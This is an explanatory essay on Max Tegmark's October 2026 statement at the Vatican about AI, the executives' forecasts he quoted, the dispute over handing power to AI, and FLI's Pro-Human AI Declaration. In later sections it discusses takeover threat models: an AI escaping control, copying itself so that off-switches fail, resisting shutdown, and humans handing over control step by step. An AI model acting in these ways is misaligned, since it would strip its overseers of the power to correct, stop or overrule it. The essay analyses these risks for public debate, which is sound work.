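# Max Tegmark on the Vatican's Moral Leadership on AI

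## What Max Tegmark said at the Vatican in October 2026

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and chair of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from artificial intelligence and other technologies. On 30 October 2026 he took part in a meeting about AI at the Vatican, the central government of the Catholic Church, known in diplomacy and treaties as the "Holy See". In a press statement, he warned that the heads of top AI companies expect machines to end up in charge. He added that "with strong moral leadership" the Vatican could help put the technology on a "better pro-human path".

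Tegmark's two-sentence statement contains an argument about how AI might change direction and who could help bring that about, though a reader could easily take it for a guest's courtesy to his host. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has acted on that argument for some time. *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, its May 2026 newsletter issue, mentions a religious outreach lead on the staff and a round of grants for religious projects on AI.

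### The hosts and the commission

Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. Older reports call him its president, and Anthony Aguirre is its chief executive. According to *Magnificent Humanity*, an explainer on FLI's website (Boyd, 2026), the institute has more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe and considers itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank. FLI describes its focus as "steering transformative technology towards benefitting life and away from extreme large-scale risks". Much of its recent work opposes the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

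FLI's co-host, the Pontifical Academy for Life, is the Vatican's bioethics body and is headed by Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro. The academy's interest in AI predates the current wave of chatbots. It promoted the Rome Call for AI Ethics, an international appeal first signed on 28 February 2020.

The scientists had come mainly to talk to a third body, the Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence ("dicastery" is the Vatican's word for a government department). Pope Leo XIV created it in May 2026 to coordinate the Vatican's offices on AI. Four dicasteries and three pontifical academies sent people to its first session on 17 June, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026). That dicastery, under Cardinal Michael Czerny, coordinates the commission for its first year.

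In June the members broadly agreed on two jobs. They would share information internally and think about how the Holy See's own institutions use AI, and they would serve as a point of reference for the many Catholic initiatives in the field. The first steps they discussed were modest, such as mapping what already existed and working on guidelines for AI use inside the Holy See. None of this involves regulating anyone outside the Vatican. When Tegmark addressed the coordinating committee in October, it was less than six months old and still working out how it would operate.

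Pope Leo devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026 and released it ten days later. An encyclical is a long teaching letter from a pope, among the most authoritative documents he issues. Boyd compares the ranking of papal statements to ordinary speech, where a considered judgement commits the speaker to more than an off-the-cuff remark, and a solemn oath to more still. A pope's comment at a press conference ranks near the bottom of that scale and an encyclical well above it. Popes address encyclicals to the bishops first, and some of them also to "all people of good will".

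### The meeting of 30 October

The meeting, "The Future of AI: A Dialogue Between the Vatican and the Scientific World", took place in the Casina Pio IV, a sixteenth-century villa in the Vatican Gardens. Vatican News, the Holy See's own news service, published the fullest account of the day.

Sister Helen Alford, president of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, and Czerny opened the proceedings. Alford warned about technological and economic power collecting in a few hands, and argued that social justice has to shape the design of a technology from the start. Czerny then told the scientists that the commission was particularly interested in moving from words and ideas to possible policies and concrete actions. He asked them who should do what, and how the Church could act as a guide. Pegoraro introduced the discussion and described the challenge as keeping human responsibility clearly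 identifiable and turning ethical principles into tools for evaluation and governance.

Tegmark spoke in the morning session, along with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila, the Canadian AI institute that AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan theologian and the scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation, moderated. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, then gave an improvised commentary on all three talks. In *Report from the Vatican*, Marcus (2026) describes the occasion as a small private meeting just before the group saw the pope.

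The speakers agreed that the present course is bad, but they stressed different things. Russell warned that everyone could die if the leading developers succeed, and he wanted them to build systems that stay under control instead of pursuing superhuman machines. Pisano also wanted safer technical designs, along with laws, treaties and public policies. She complained that fascination with what AI can do had crowded out attention to human intelligence and creativity. Marcus called the current path "untenable" and agreed with Pisano that too many people think it is the only one. Benanti said that everyone has agreed on the principles for years, and that the people who build and study these systems were now asking for something harder: binding rules, bodies able to check compliance, and a person who answers for each decision in which a machine takes part.

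Leo received a group of the participants that same morning in the Consistory Hall of the Apostolic Palace. He read his address from a chair, 17 days after surgeons had removed part of his right lung, according to *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, an issue of the Catholic newsletter Letters from Leo. He gave them five considerations drawn from the encyclical, the first being that AI's future is not fixed in advance. In the official text of the address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he said that people recognise the direction they ought to take but are not doing enough to move along it.

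Father Andrea Ciucci, the Academy's chancellor, moderated the day's final discussion. The day closed with a screening of *Moloch*, a short film by the British director Tom Cozens about a race to develop AI in which economic competition overrides any consideration of the consequences. The production company Owl In Space made the film with FLI, so the co-host supplied both a keynote speaker and the closing film. This is relevant to how the Vatican came to hear this diagnosis.

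### The two sentences

Catholic World News, the news service of the website Catholic Culture, reported Tegmark's statement the next day and linked to the Academy's press release. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* quotes the statement in full. In the first sentence, Tegmark attributes to "Top AI CEOs" the predictions that "AI will be in charge, not humans" and that "We’ll be the first species ever to design our own descendants". "With strong moral leadership," he says in the second, "the Vatican can help steer AI development onto a better pro-human path."

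Much of the vocabulary is FLI's own. The institute uses "steer" to describe its mission. "Pro-human" comes from the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a statement of principles that FLI and a broad coalition published in March 2026, and "better path" matches *A Better Path for AI*, a framework FLI launched that spring. To someone who follows FLI, "a better pro-human path" refers to a fairly specific programme, but most people at the Vatican and most readers of the press release would probably have taken it as a general phrase about technology that is good for people.

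The claim is also weaker than it first sounds. Tegmark said that the Vatican *can help*, meaning that it is able to contribute to a result that others would also have to work for. He did not predict that it will change the course of AI, or even that it will try. This makes the claim easy to defend, because it could be true even if the Vatican played only a minor part.

### How the press rendered it

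News outlets presented the statement in noticeably different ways, mostly, it seems, because journalists framed or translated the same few words differently. Catholic World News linked its quotation to the Academy's release, and the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa attributed its story to the Holy See's press office.

Catholic World News went furthest. Its headline has Tegmark hailing the Vatican's "strong moral leadership", and its opening sentence repeats this. The three quoted words are his. The possessive in front of them is not, and the possessive is what turns the remark into a compliment, because it presents the leadership as something the Vatican already has. (The full quotation comes a few paragraphs down, so an attentive reader can notice the difference.)

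The Spanish version of Vatican News also referred to the "firm moral leadership" *of the Vatican* as something that already exists. It said this leadership *podría contribuir*, "could contribute", to guiding the technology, which is weaker than Tegmark's "can". It also changed his "better pro-human path" to one that is "truly favourable to the human being", which loses both the comparison between two paths and the link to FLI's programme. The report leaves out his prediction about designing our own descendants.

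24 Chasa's *Папа Лъв XIV призова за диалог между науката и етиката* presented the remark as a demand, reporting that Tegmark "called for" strong moral leadership in managing the technological revolution, without saying in that sentence who should lead. The direct quotation that follows keeps the original's conditional form: with strong moral leadership, the Vatican can help direct AI onto a better path, one "placing the human at the centre". The article paraphrases the first sentence more loosely, changing the executives' prediction about descendants into a prediction that people may lose control of their own creations, which is more alarming and not obviously the same idea.

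Letters from Leo stayed closest to the source, writing that the Vatican, with strong moral leadership, can help steer the technology. The Associated Press story, which probably had the widest reach, covered the pope's request for institutions that would put ethical principles into practice and did not mention Tegmark.

### Praise, appeal or conditional forecast

English grammar alone does not settle which of these versions is right. An opening "with" phrase can describe something the subject already has, as in "With long legs, herons can wade in deep water." It can also set a condition, as in "With regular watering, the tree can recover," which doesn't imply that the tree is being watered.

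Tegmark's sentence could in principle be read like the one about the herons, as praise for leadership the Vatican already shows and a prediction that it will have some effect. If it is more like the one about the tree, he was making a conditional forecast that the Vatican can help *if* it leads strongly, which leaves open whether it is doing so. A conditional forecast can also be an appeal. Someone who tells a gardener that the tree can recover with regular watering is usually asking the gardener to water it.

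The wording favours the conditional reading. If Tegmark had meant leadership the Vatican already provides, he could easily have said "with *its* strong moral leadership", but he left out "its". Leadership is also something an institution provides on some occasions and not on others, rather than a permanent trait. And the hosts were treating the matter as open that morning, since Czerny had asked the scientists how the Church could act as a guide. A sentence about what the Vatican *can* do with strong leadership reads naturally as an answer to him.

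Tegmark had made similar remarks at an AI forum in the Vatican Gardens on 24 October 2024, when Francis was still pope. Catholic News Service (CNS) reported him as saying that the Church had a valuable role to play in providing "clear moral leadership" against the harms of new technology. He cited human cloning as a precedent, saying that the Church came out against it and that it is now illegal everywhere. He said the Church must advocate a pause in the development of superintelligence and of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at many kinds of task, until somebody works out how to control them.

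He was blunter in September 2025, four months into Leo's papacy, when he joined a round table on AI at the World Meeting on Human Fraternity in Rome. "We really need moral leadership on this issue," he told Religion News Service (*Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’*, 2025), so he apparently thought it was still lacking. In the same interview he complained that a new pasta dish has to pass more checks before release than a superintelligence would, and said he would be "delighted" if the pope wrote an encyclical making clear that AI should be "our tool, not our master". He also signed an appeal asking Leo for leadership on several principles and red lines, including keeping AI "a tool, not an authority" (Future of Life Institute, *AI at the Vatican*).

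Leo's encyclical on AI gives some support to reading Tegmark's phrase "strong moral leadership" as praise. Leo published it eight months after Tegmark wished for one, and Tegmark may well have been acknowledging it when he returned to the Vatican and used the phrase. FLI's newsletter called the encyclical "a welcome voice", and Will Jones, FLI's religious outreach lead, found in it many of the principles FLI had been promoting.

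But Jones had also published an essay that month arguing, according to the Future of Life Institute's own summary, that the Catholic Church can *again* be a moral leader on technology by opposing superintelligence. Tegmark made a similar claim in October, that the Church can lead if it does something further. His statements in the press release contain no praise comparable to that of Marcus, another guest at the October meeting, who wrote that Leo is "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders".

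Tegmark's remark is therefore best read as a conditional forecast, which he was most likely using as an appeal. It may also be a compliment, since people don't usually ask for moral leadership from an institution they think incapable of it. The press version with "hails" is the least accurate, and the difference affects how to test the claim. If Tegmark had praised the Vatican's existing leadership, a critic could refute him by showing that this leadership is weak or that nobody follows it. A weak record would not refute the conditional forecast, though it would be a reason to doubt that the condition will be met.

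### What he recommended to the commission

Tegmark apparently gave the commission recommendations as well as an exhortation. In improvised remarks that he later published, Marcus said that he agreed with "many of his recommendations, for what the commission might put forward", though perhaps not all of them.

Neither Marcus nor the reports by Catholic World News, Vatican News, 24 Chasa and AP give the items on the list. In a later newsletter, the Future of Life Institute advertised an item called "Our visit with Pope Leo XIV", which may contain its own account of the day.

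His earlier requests allow only a guess at what he asked for in October 2026. In 2024 he wanted the Church to advocate a pause. In 2025 he wanted a papal statement that AI must remain a tool, and safety requirements that a company would have to meet before releasing a superintelligence. The papal statement, or something close to it, now exists. If his views have not changed much, the pause and the safety requirements would be the obvious remaining requests to make of a commission that wants to turn ideas into policies. But the commission's limited remit might have led him to ask for something smaller.

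He also seems to have said very little in public about Leo himself. The clearest example is his wish for an encyclical, which he expressed before Leo had written one. FLI's newsletter reaction to *Magnifica humanitas* in May quoted Jones and not Tegmark, and the press accounts of 30 October contain no comment by Tegmark on the address Leo gave to his group that morning.

### The argument in five premises

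Two sentences in a press release leave a good deal unsaid. Written out in full, the argument needs at least these premises:

1. The leaders of the top AI companies expect AI, and not people, to be in charge. Tegmark states this one outright, by quotation.
2. A better, pro-human path exists. He takes this for granted when he names the destination, and the word "better" brings in a value judgement as well, namely that a world with AI in charge would be worse.
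3. It is still possible to change course. "Steer" would be the wrong verb otherwise.
4. The Vatican can exercise strong moral leadership on AI. That requires moral authority, the standing that makes others take a speaker's moral judgement seriously without being forced to, and it requires using this authority to bring others to act.
5. Leadership of this kind can help to change the course.

The executives' predictions only add urgency to the argument. If Tegmark had quoted the executives unfairly, or they had been exaggerating, the Vatican might still be able to help steer AI, but there would be less reason to hurry. The other four premises all have to hold, because if there were no better path, or no remaining chance to reach it, even the most admired pope would have nothing to contribute.

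The argument's weakest point is probably the word "strong", because a milder reading of it makes one of the last two premises easier to accept and the other harder. The Vatican can easily provide mild leadership, such as restating that technology should serve people, but this seems unlikely to influence a company or government that is racing its rivals. A demand to halt work on superintelligence might have more effect, but it is much harder for the Vatican to make and sustain. The argument works only if some level of leadership is both within the Vatican's reach and enough to make a difference.

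## The prediction that AI, not humans, will be in charge

Tegmark did not name the "Top AI CEOs" he quoted. The line about AI being in charge almost certainly comes from Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla and founded the AI company xAI. He was answering an audience question in 2025. The line about designing our own descendants comes from a 2017 blog post by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both men have since said much more on the subject, and some of it doesn't fit the way Tegmark used their quotes.

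### Where the quotations come from

At Tesla's annual shareholder meeting in Texas on 6 November 2025, a shareholder suggested that money might become obsolete in the world of "sustainable abundance" Musk had been describing, and asked whether powerful people would have to give up their power to get there. Musk replied that in the long term "the AI is going to be in charge to be totally frank, not humans". He said it is difficult to imagine that any humans will be in charge if AI vastly exceeds the sum of human intelligence, so "we just need to make sure the AI is friendly".

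Tegmark's version tidies the wording and drops both "long term" and the remark about friendliness, but it keeps the main claim.

The prediction is based on the idea that greater intelligence brings power. Musk has also said that if people have only 1% of all intelligence, it is hard to imagine them in charge of AI. This inference plainly fails among people, since presidents and generals are rarely the cleverest people in their countries. It is more plausible for a gap like the one between species, which is what Musk has in mind. But AI developers have at least some influence over what their systems do, as Musk assumes in his remark about friendliness, whereas chimpanzees did not build humans or have any say in what humans would want.

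The other quotation comes from *The Merge*, a 2017 post on Altman's personal blog. He was then co-chair of OpenAI and ran the start-up investor Y Combinator; he became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. Altman thought humans and machines had already begun to merge, because phones and social media feeds were shaping what people did and felt. Right after the line about descendants, he guessed at two outcomes. In one, humanity acts as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fades into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.) In the other, people work out how to merge successfully.

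Altman thought a merge between humans and AI was probably the best case. He argued that if both want to be the dominant species, they will come into conflict, so it would be better to have "one team" whose members all care about each other. He defined merging loosely, to include both putting electrodes in the brain and becoming close friends with a chatbot.

The line about descendants concerns who comes after us, not who gives the orders. If the merge went well, people would still be in charge, in some altered form. Tegmark's pairing makes the two quotations sound like one forecast, but Altman was describing a choice and saying which option he preferred. Altman ended the post by asking the world to start coordinating, since that takes time, and Tegmark would probably agree.

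### What Musk and Altman say now

Musk has since attached dates to his forecast. In July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. She asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. According to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he answered "I think it is unlikely" and added that it is hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge. The chimpanzee comparison makes it clear that he meant human control is unlikely, though his answer alone is ambiguous. In a longer transcript on Cockatoo, he says people should try to make sure that AI has good values and cares about humanity, and that he thinks it probably will.

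He sounded cheerful about all this. He saw no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots, and said that even if a stop button existed "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely result is abundance for everyone. This is a preference as well as a forecast. Yet in the same interview he backed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a partly private, partly public regulator. He also suggested that the leading companies hold regular calls and give competitors early access to review their models. These proposals suggest he thinks people can still influence how AI develops.

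Altman has moved in the opposite direction, at least in public. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and not "entities to replace them". The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) quotes this line in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* and doesn't believe it. Torres points to a 2016 interview in which Altman said he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud, and to the 2017 post. Much of this evidence is old, but Torres also cites a 2025 post in which Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly", so Altman had not dropped the idea by then.

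In September 2026 Altman said it would be "unacceptable" for humanity to lose control of the future to AI, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay, "People must remain in control of the future". They proposed limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people, and wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. In the essay's closing commitment, as summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI says it would prefer to go without superintelligence if the only way to get it is for people to lose control of their future.

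Altman and Brockman accept much of Musk's reasoning. They think people may be unable to control a system far beyond human understanding, even if it is perfectly aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its makers intend. Musk concludes from the gap in intelligence that people will lose control, while Altman and Brockman conclude that someone should limit the gap. The limit would loosen as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow. In the post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman left it to society to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Much therefore depends on where the first limit is set and who checks it.

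The essay appeared a month after Tegmark spoke, so he couldn't have cited it, but Altman's statements of May and September were already public. "Have predicted" is literally true of a nine-year-old blog post, but listeners at the Vatican would have assumed the prediction was current.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

Later that autumn AI executives began to argue publicly about whether anyone in their industry *wants* machines in charge. Early in November, Altman said that curing cancer is "a terrible sales pitch" if it means people lose all control and voice in the future. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that society should not be okay with a "handover" to AI. Three days later Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hold the view their rivals were attacking. According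 to Yeni Şafak's summary, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, some employees associated with chief executive Dario Amodei think that humans will, and should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it.

Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reproduced in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He thinks that even if they were right, people should not trade legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, and that this applies "word for word" to rule by AI.

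He then accused his critics of confusing government by AI with the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thinks automating tasks can save many lives, but he would consider limits where it destroys jobs too quickly or where AI systems build their own successors with too little human supervision.

His reply did not address some awkward material. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, an AFP news agency story, cites two earlier remarks. In February 2026 he spoke of wanting to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. This fits his distinction well enough, because those cases are still tasks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order humans around. That is harder to reconcile with automating tasks, although a person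 can predict something he opposes. AFP also quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company credits Claude with more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September and describes each version as speeding up work on the next. So Anthropic has already gone a long way with the kind of automation that worries Amodei most.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that expecting a handover is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and that only some of those who expect one think it is good. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, from the newsletter Obsolete, criticizes Amodei on different grounds, arguing that a truly democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology at all, and that nobody has voted on that. If this is right, companies are already making large decisions on everyone's behalf,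 whatever they promise about keeping humans in control later.

### What "in charge" can mean

Much of this quarrel arises because people use one phrase to mean different things. Someone who says that AI will be in charge may be making a forecast, as Musk was at the Tesla meeting, or expressing a wish. Torres attributes to Google co-founder Larry Page the view that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, though the wording comes from Tegmark, who summarised Page's position after hearing him argue with Musk. Musk's own view is close to this. He has said it is a good thing if intelligence spreads into the future, ideally with human intelligence included, and has called himself "very pro-human" because he wants people to be "along for the ride".

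The phrase can also be a warning that AI will take over unless somebody acts, which is how Tegmark used it. Or it can refer to a handover, where people choose to let AI make certain decisions. A handover is an action, while forecasts, wishes and warnings are attitudes to something that may happen. One person can easily hold several of these attitudes at once.

A passenger in a self-driving car picks the destination and hands over the steering for one trip. This is serious because lives depend on it, but the passenger can get out and the authorities can take the car off the road. Someone who predicts that AI will do most of the driving is saying fairly little about who will run the world. Many people want AI to do most of the driving, and a warning about it would mostly concern crashes.

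An AI that runs a company is a harder case. If it hires and fires, sets prices and signs contracts, Amodei's old prediction about AI leaders ordering people around would be literally true inside that firm. The directors would still have the formal power to remove the AI, but they might not understand its decisions well enough to judge them. If their competitors all used similar systems, going back to human managers could ruin the business. An economy run this way could arise without anyone wanting it, because each board could make a sensible choice for its own firm. Altman and Brockman seem to worry about something like this. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, they reject a gradual handover of control, and Altman said that preventing one means taking account of competitive pressure and of both accidental and intentional transfers.

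Once nobody can switch an AI off, people have fully lost control of it and can no longer correct, stop or overrule it on important matters. This is the situation Musk forecasts. Even a kind AI would be in charge if nobody could overrule it. People might reach this point by handing over one decision after another, or an AI might escape their control without anyone having agreed to it. Even if people agreed at the start, they could no longer withdraw their consent, so it seems wrong to keep calling the arrangement voluntary.

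The three cases differ mainly in whether people can take back control, and much less in how important the task is. A self-driving car makes life-and-death decisions every minute without threatening human self-government, but an AI that manages a routine payment system might threaten it if no one could remove the AI.

Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible futures involving advanced AI. In one, called "Descendants", AIs replace humanity but give it a graceful exit, and people come to regard them as worthy heirs, much as parents are proud of a child who outdoes them. In another, a benevolent dictator AI runs society and people mostly live well. In a third, a "zookeeper" AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals. AI does not rule in some of the others, including one where humans confine a superintelligence and use it as a slave and another where a human surveillance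 state bans research into superintelligence. Tegmark presented these futures as material for a public discussion about which one people want. He described the "Descendants" future sympathetically in the book, but at the Vatican he used it as an example of a future to avoid.

### Whether developers "admit" that everyone may die

Some of the futures in Tegmark's book have AI in charge and people alive and comfortable. Stuart Russell's warning on the same day was much starker. In the statement that Catholic Culture quoted alongside Tegmark's, Russell said that the leading developers "admit" there is "a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeed in building superhuman machines. Several of them have gone on record about the danger:

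- In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*.
- In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that made reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no odds.
- In February 2025 Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20%, TIME reports.
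- In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".
- In July 2026 Minton Beddoes twice reminded Musk of his earlier estimate of 10 to 20%. He first replied that the risk is "not zero", and then talked about the heat death of the universe.
- In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, put the risk over the next decade at more than 10%. Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026) describes this as the chance of a catastrophe, while Inc. Russia describes it as the chance that AI kills all of humanity.

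Musk's 20% comes closest to what Russell said. Amodei's figure covers bad outcomes that many people would survive. Hubinger wrote that month, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", but he leads safety work and doesn't run the company. Altman and Hassabis signed a statement about extinction risk, which shows they took the risk seriously in 2023 but not how likely they thought it was.

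Russell's claim is also conditional, since he was talking about the chance that everyone dies *if the developers succeed*. Most of the figures above are overall chances, which already allow for the possibility that superhuman machines never arrive. If such machines are the only way for AI to kill everyone, then

chance of extinction given success = overall chance of extinction ÷ chance of success.

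Suppose someone puts the overall chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and the chance of superhuman AI in that time at 50%. The chance of extinction if superhuman AI is built is then 20%. So the published figures probably understate the risk Russell had in mind, which helps his case.

His wording is still too strong. "A good chance" often suggests something close to even odds, and nobody on the list has put the risk that high, though it's easy to see why Russell would call one in five a good chance when everyone could die. "Admit" is also a problem because it implies that these numbers are facts, when they are guesses. Musk's estimate went from 20% to "not zero" in 17 months, while AI became far more capable, and the change he described was a decision to be optimistic. It would be fair to say that several leading developers think their work could kill everyone, and that some of them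 put the chance of disaster at one in ten or more.

### Objections to relying on the executives' words

Critics have long suspected that talk of AI taking over is a way to sell AI. A product that might rule the world sounds impressive to investors, and rules written in response to fear may favour companies that can afford to comply. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Reed Albergotti (2025), who reported the clash in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also cited the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks the company still benefits from their concern.

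What people in the AI industry have given up over their fears is better evidence of sincerity than what they say in interviews. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 after accusing the industry of racing towards a superintelligence that can improve itself. OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month came at a "real competitive cost". The resignations and the pause don't show that the fears are correct, but they make it unlikely that the warnings are purely marketing.

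Reassuring predictions can also be marketing. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) describes both companies as promoting "hype and doom", with Altman more optimistic about jobs. Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. If commercial motives are a reason to discount Musk's forecast, they are also a reason to discount Altman's promise of tools that won't replace anyone and Amodei's own assurances.

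A different complaint is that Musk makes a prediction without offering a plan. He told The Economist that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and never meant to speed AI up. That is a fair defence against the charge that he wants humans to lose control, but a weaker excuse for not having a plan, because he founded an AI company and was telling Tesla's shareholders about spending tens of billions of dollars on training computers for its robots. By his own account, he could either be sad about the acceleration or "join the club", and he joined. When people make predictions about something they are building, it's reasonable to ask what they are doing to prevent a bad outcome, and Altman and Brockman have at least begun to answer.

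The strongest objection to Tegmark's statement is that two executives don't represent the whole industry. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes how much the industry's leaders disagreed that summer. Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wanted to put "personal superintelligence" in as many hands as possible, to protect against control by a few companies and governments. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to set up ways for countries to slow AI down together if it started to escape human control. Of the executives quoted here, only Musk now says plainly that he expects AI to be in charge, but the phrase "Top AI CEOs have predicted" makes this sound like a common view among them.

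Tegmark could have made the more modest and well-supported claim that many of the people building these systems think humans *might* lose control and want outside help to prevent it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who see a race they can't safely slow on their own and are asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. This claim would also have suited his purpose better. If Musk is right that nobody can stop what is coming, the Vatican can't steer it either, but people who are asking for outside restraint have at least some reason to listen to the Vatican.

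## What a "pro-human" path for AI means

The word "pro-human" alone rules out little, since almost nobody working on AI would call themselves anti-human, and Musk has called himself "very pro-human" while predicting that AI will be in charge. Tegmark uses it in a narrower sense, which his Future of Life Institute (FLI) and its allies set out in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). In the preamble, FLI contrasts two paths. One is a "race to replace", in which AI takes over from people as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decision-making roles. The other leads to trustworthy, controllable AI tools that help people do more.

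Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), divides the first path into races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence. In an FLI podcast, he argues for purpose-built tools that people can meaningfully control. So he is contrasting tools with replacements, and a very capable tool could still count as pro-human.

### How the declaration came about

Participants wrote the text in several workshops, and a larger group ratified it in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026. Nguyen reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that about 90 political, community and religious figures came to a Marriott hotel without knowing who else would be there. Those who spoke to her said that Tegmark had invited them. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the text but couldn't attend. At least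 94% of the attendees approved each position.

FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests usually dominate such events because of their size and funding. FLI had invited people from the industry to its 2017 Asilomar conference, which produced 23 principles for AI research that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed. The New Orleans meeting can fairly be criticized for leaving out the people who would have to carry out its plan, since it is easier to agree without them. But all three men now lead companies or laboratories in the AI race, so their presence at Asilomar doesn't seem to have achieved much either.

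FLI published the declaration on 4 March 2026, and 908 people and 313 organisations have signed it. The signatories include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The range of signatories is more impressive than their number. The list of organisations that FLI published alongside its poll includes big unions and evangelical groups, but it also includes a sports photography website and repeats several names. FLI's website for the meeting has biographies of staff from the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation, but neither organisation is on that list.

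In his biography on the same website, Will Jones, FLI's religious outreach lead, writes that his work feeds into the pro-human movement. He calls religious communities "influential avenues for change" that can help build support across party lines. Tegmark's appeal to the Vatican fits this strategy.

### The 33 principles

The published principles fall under five themes:

- Keeping humans in charge (seven principles), which covers control, off-switches, superintelligence and honesty about what systems can do.
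- Avoiding concentration of power (six), which covers monopolies, bailouts, the sharing of economic gains and democratic consent to major changes.
- Protecting the human experience (seven), mostly about children, relationships, addictive chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content.
- Human agency and liberty (six), which covers privacy, free speech and legal personhood.
- Responsibility and accountability for AI companies (seven), mostly about who pays or goes to prison when AI causes harm.

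That makes 33, the same figure as in FLI's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), an AFP report in Dawn, gives 34. The figures probably differ because the draft on the meeting's website lists "Capability Honesty" under two themes, and the final version lists it once.

Two of the principles concern control in general. People should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, and they should have the "authority and capacity" to understand, guide, forbid and override it. "Capacity" matters a lot because directors who could legally remove the AI running their firm, but couldn't judge its decisions, would have only authority. This definition of "pro-human" can include a self-driving car but not a company that only its AI understands.

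The signatories also want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Both conditions have to hold, so the public could refuse a system that scientists considered safe. This principle closely follows FLI's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. FLI names Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the statement's first signatories, along with Bannon, Rice, five Nobel laureates and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. The proposed ban has no end date, whereas FLI's 2023 open letter asked only for a pause of at least six months in training the most advanced systems.

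Operators must also be able to shut down powerful systems promptly. An off-switch on one machine is little use if the AI has copied itself to others, and a related principle rules out designs that can self-replicate, resist shutdown, autonomously improve themselves or control weapons of mass destruction. (The text has no general rule on autonomous weapons, although one participant told Nguyen that the group quickly agreed AI alone should not run lethal ones.)

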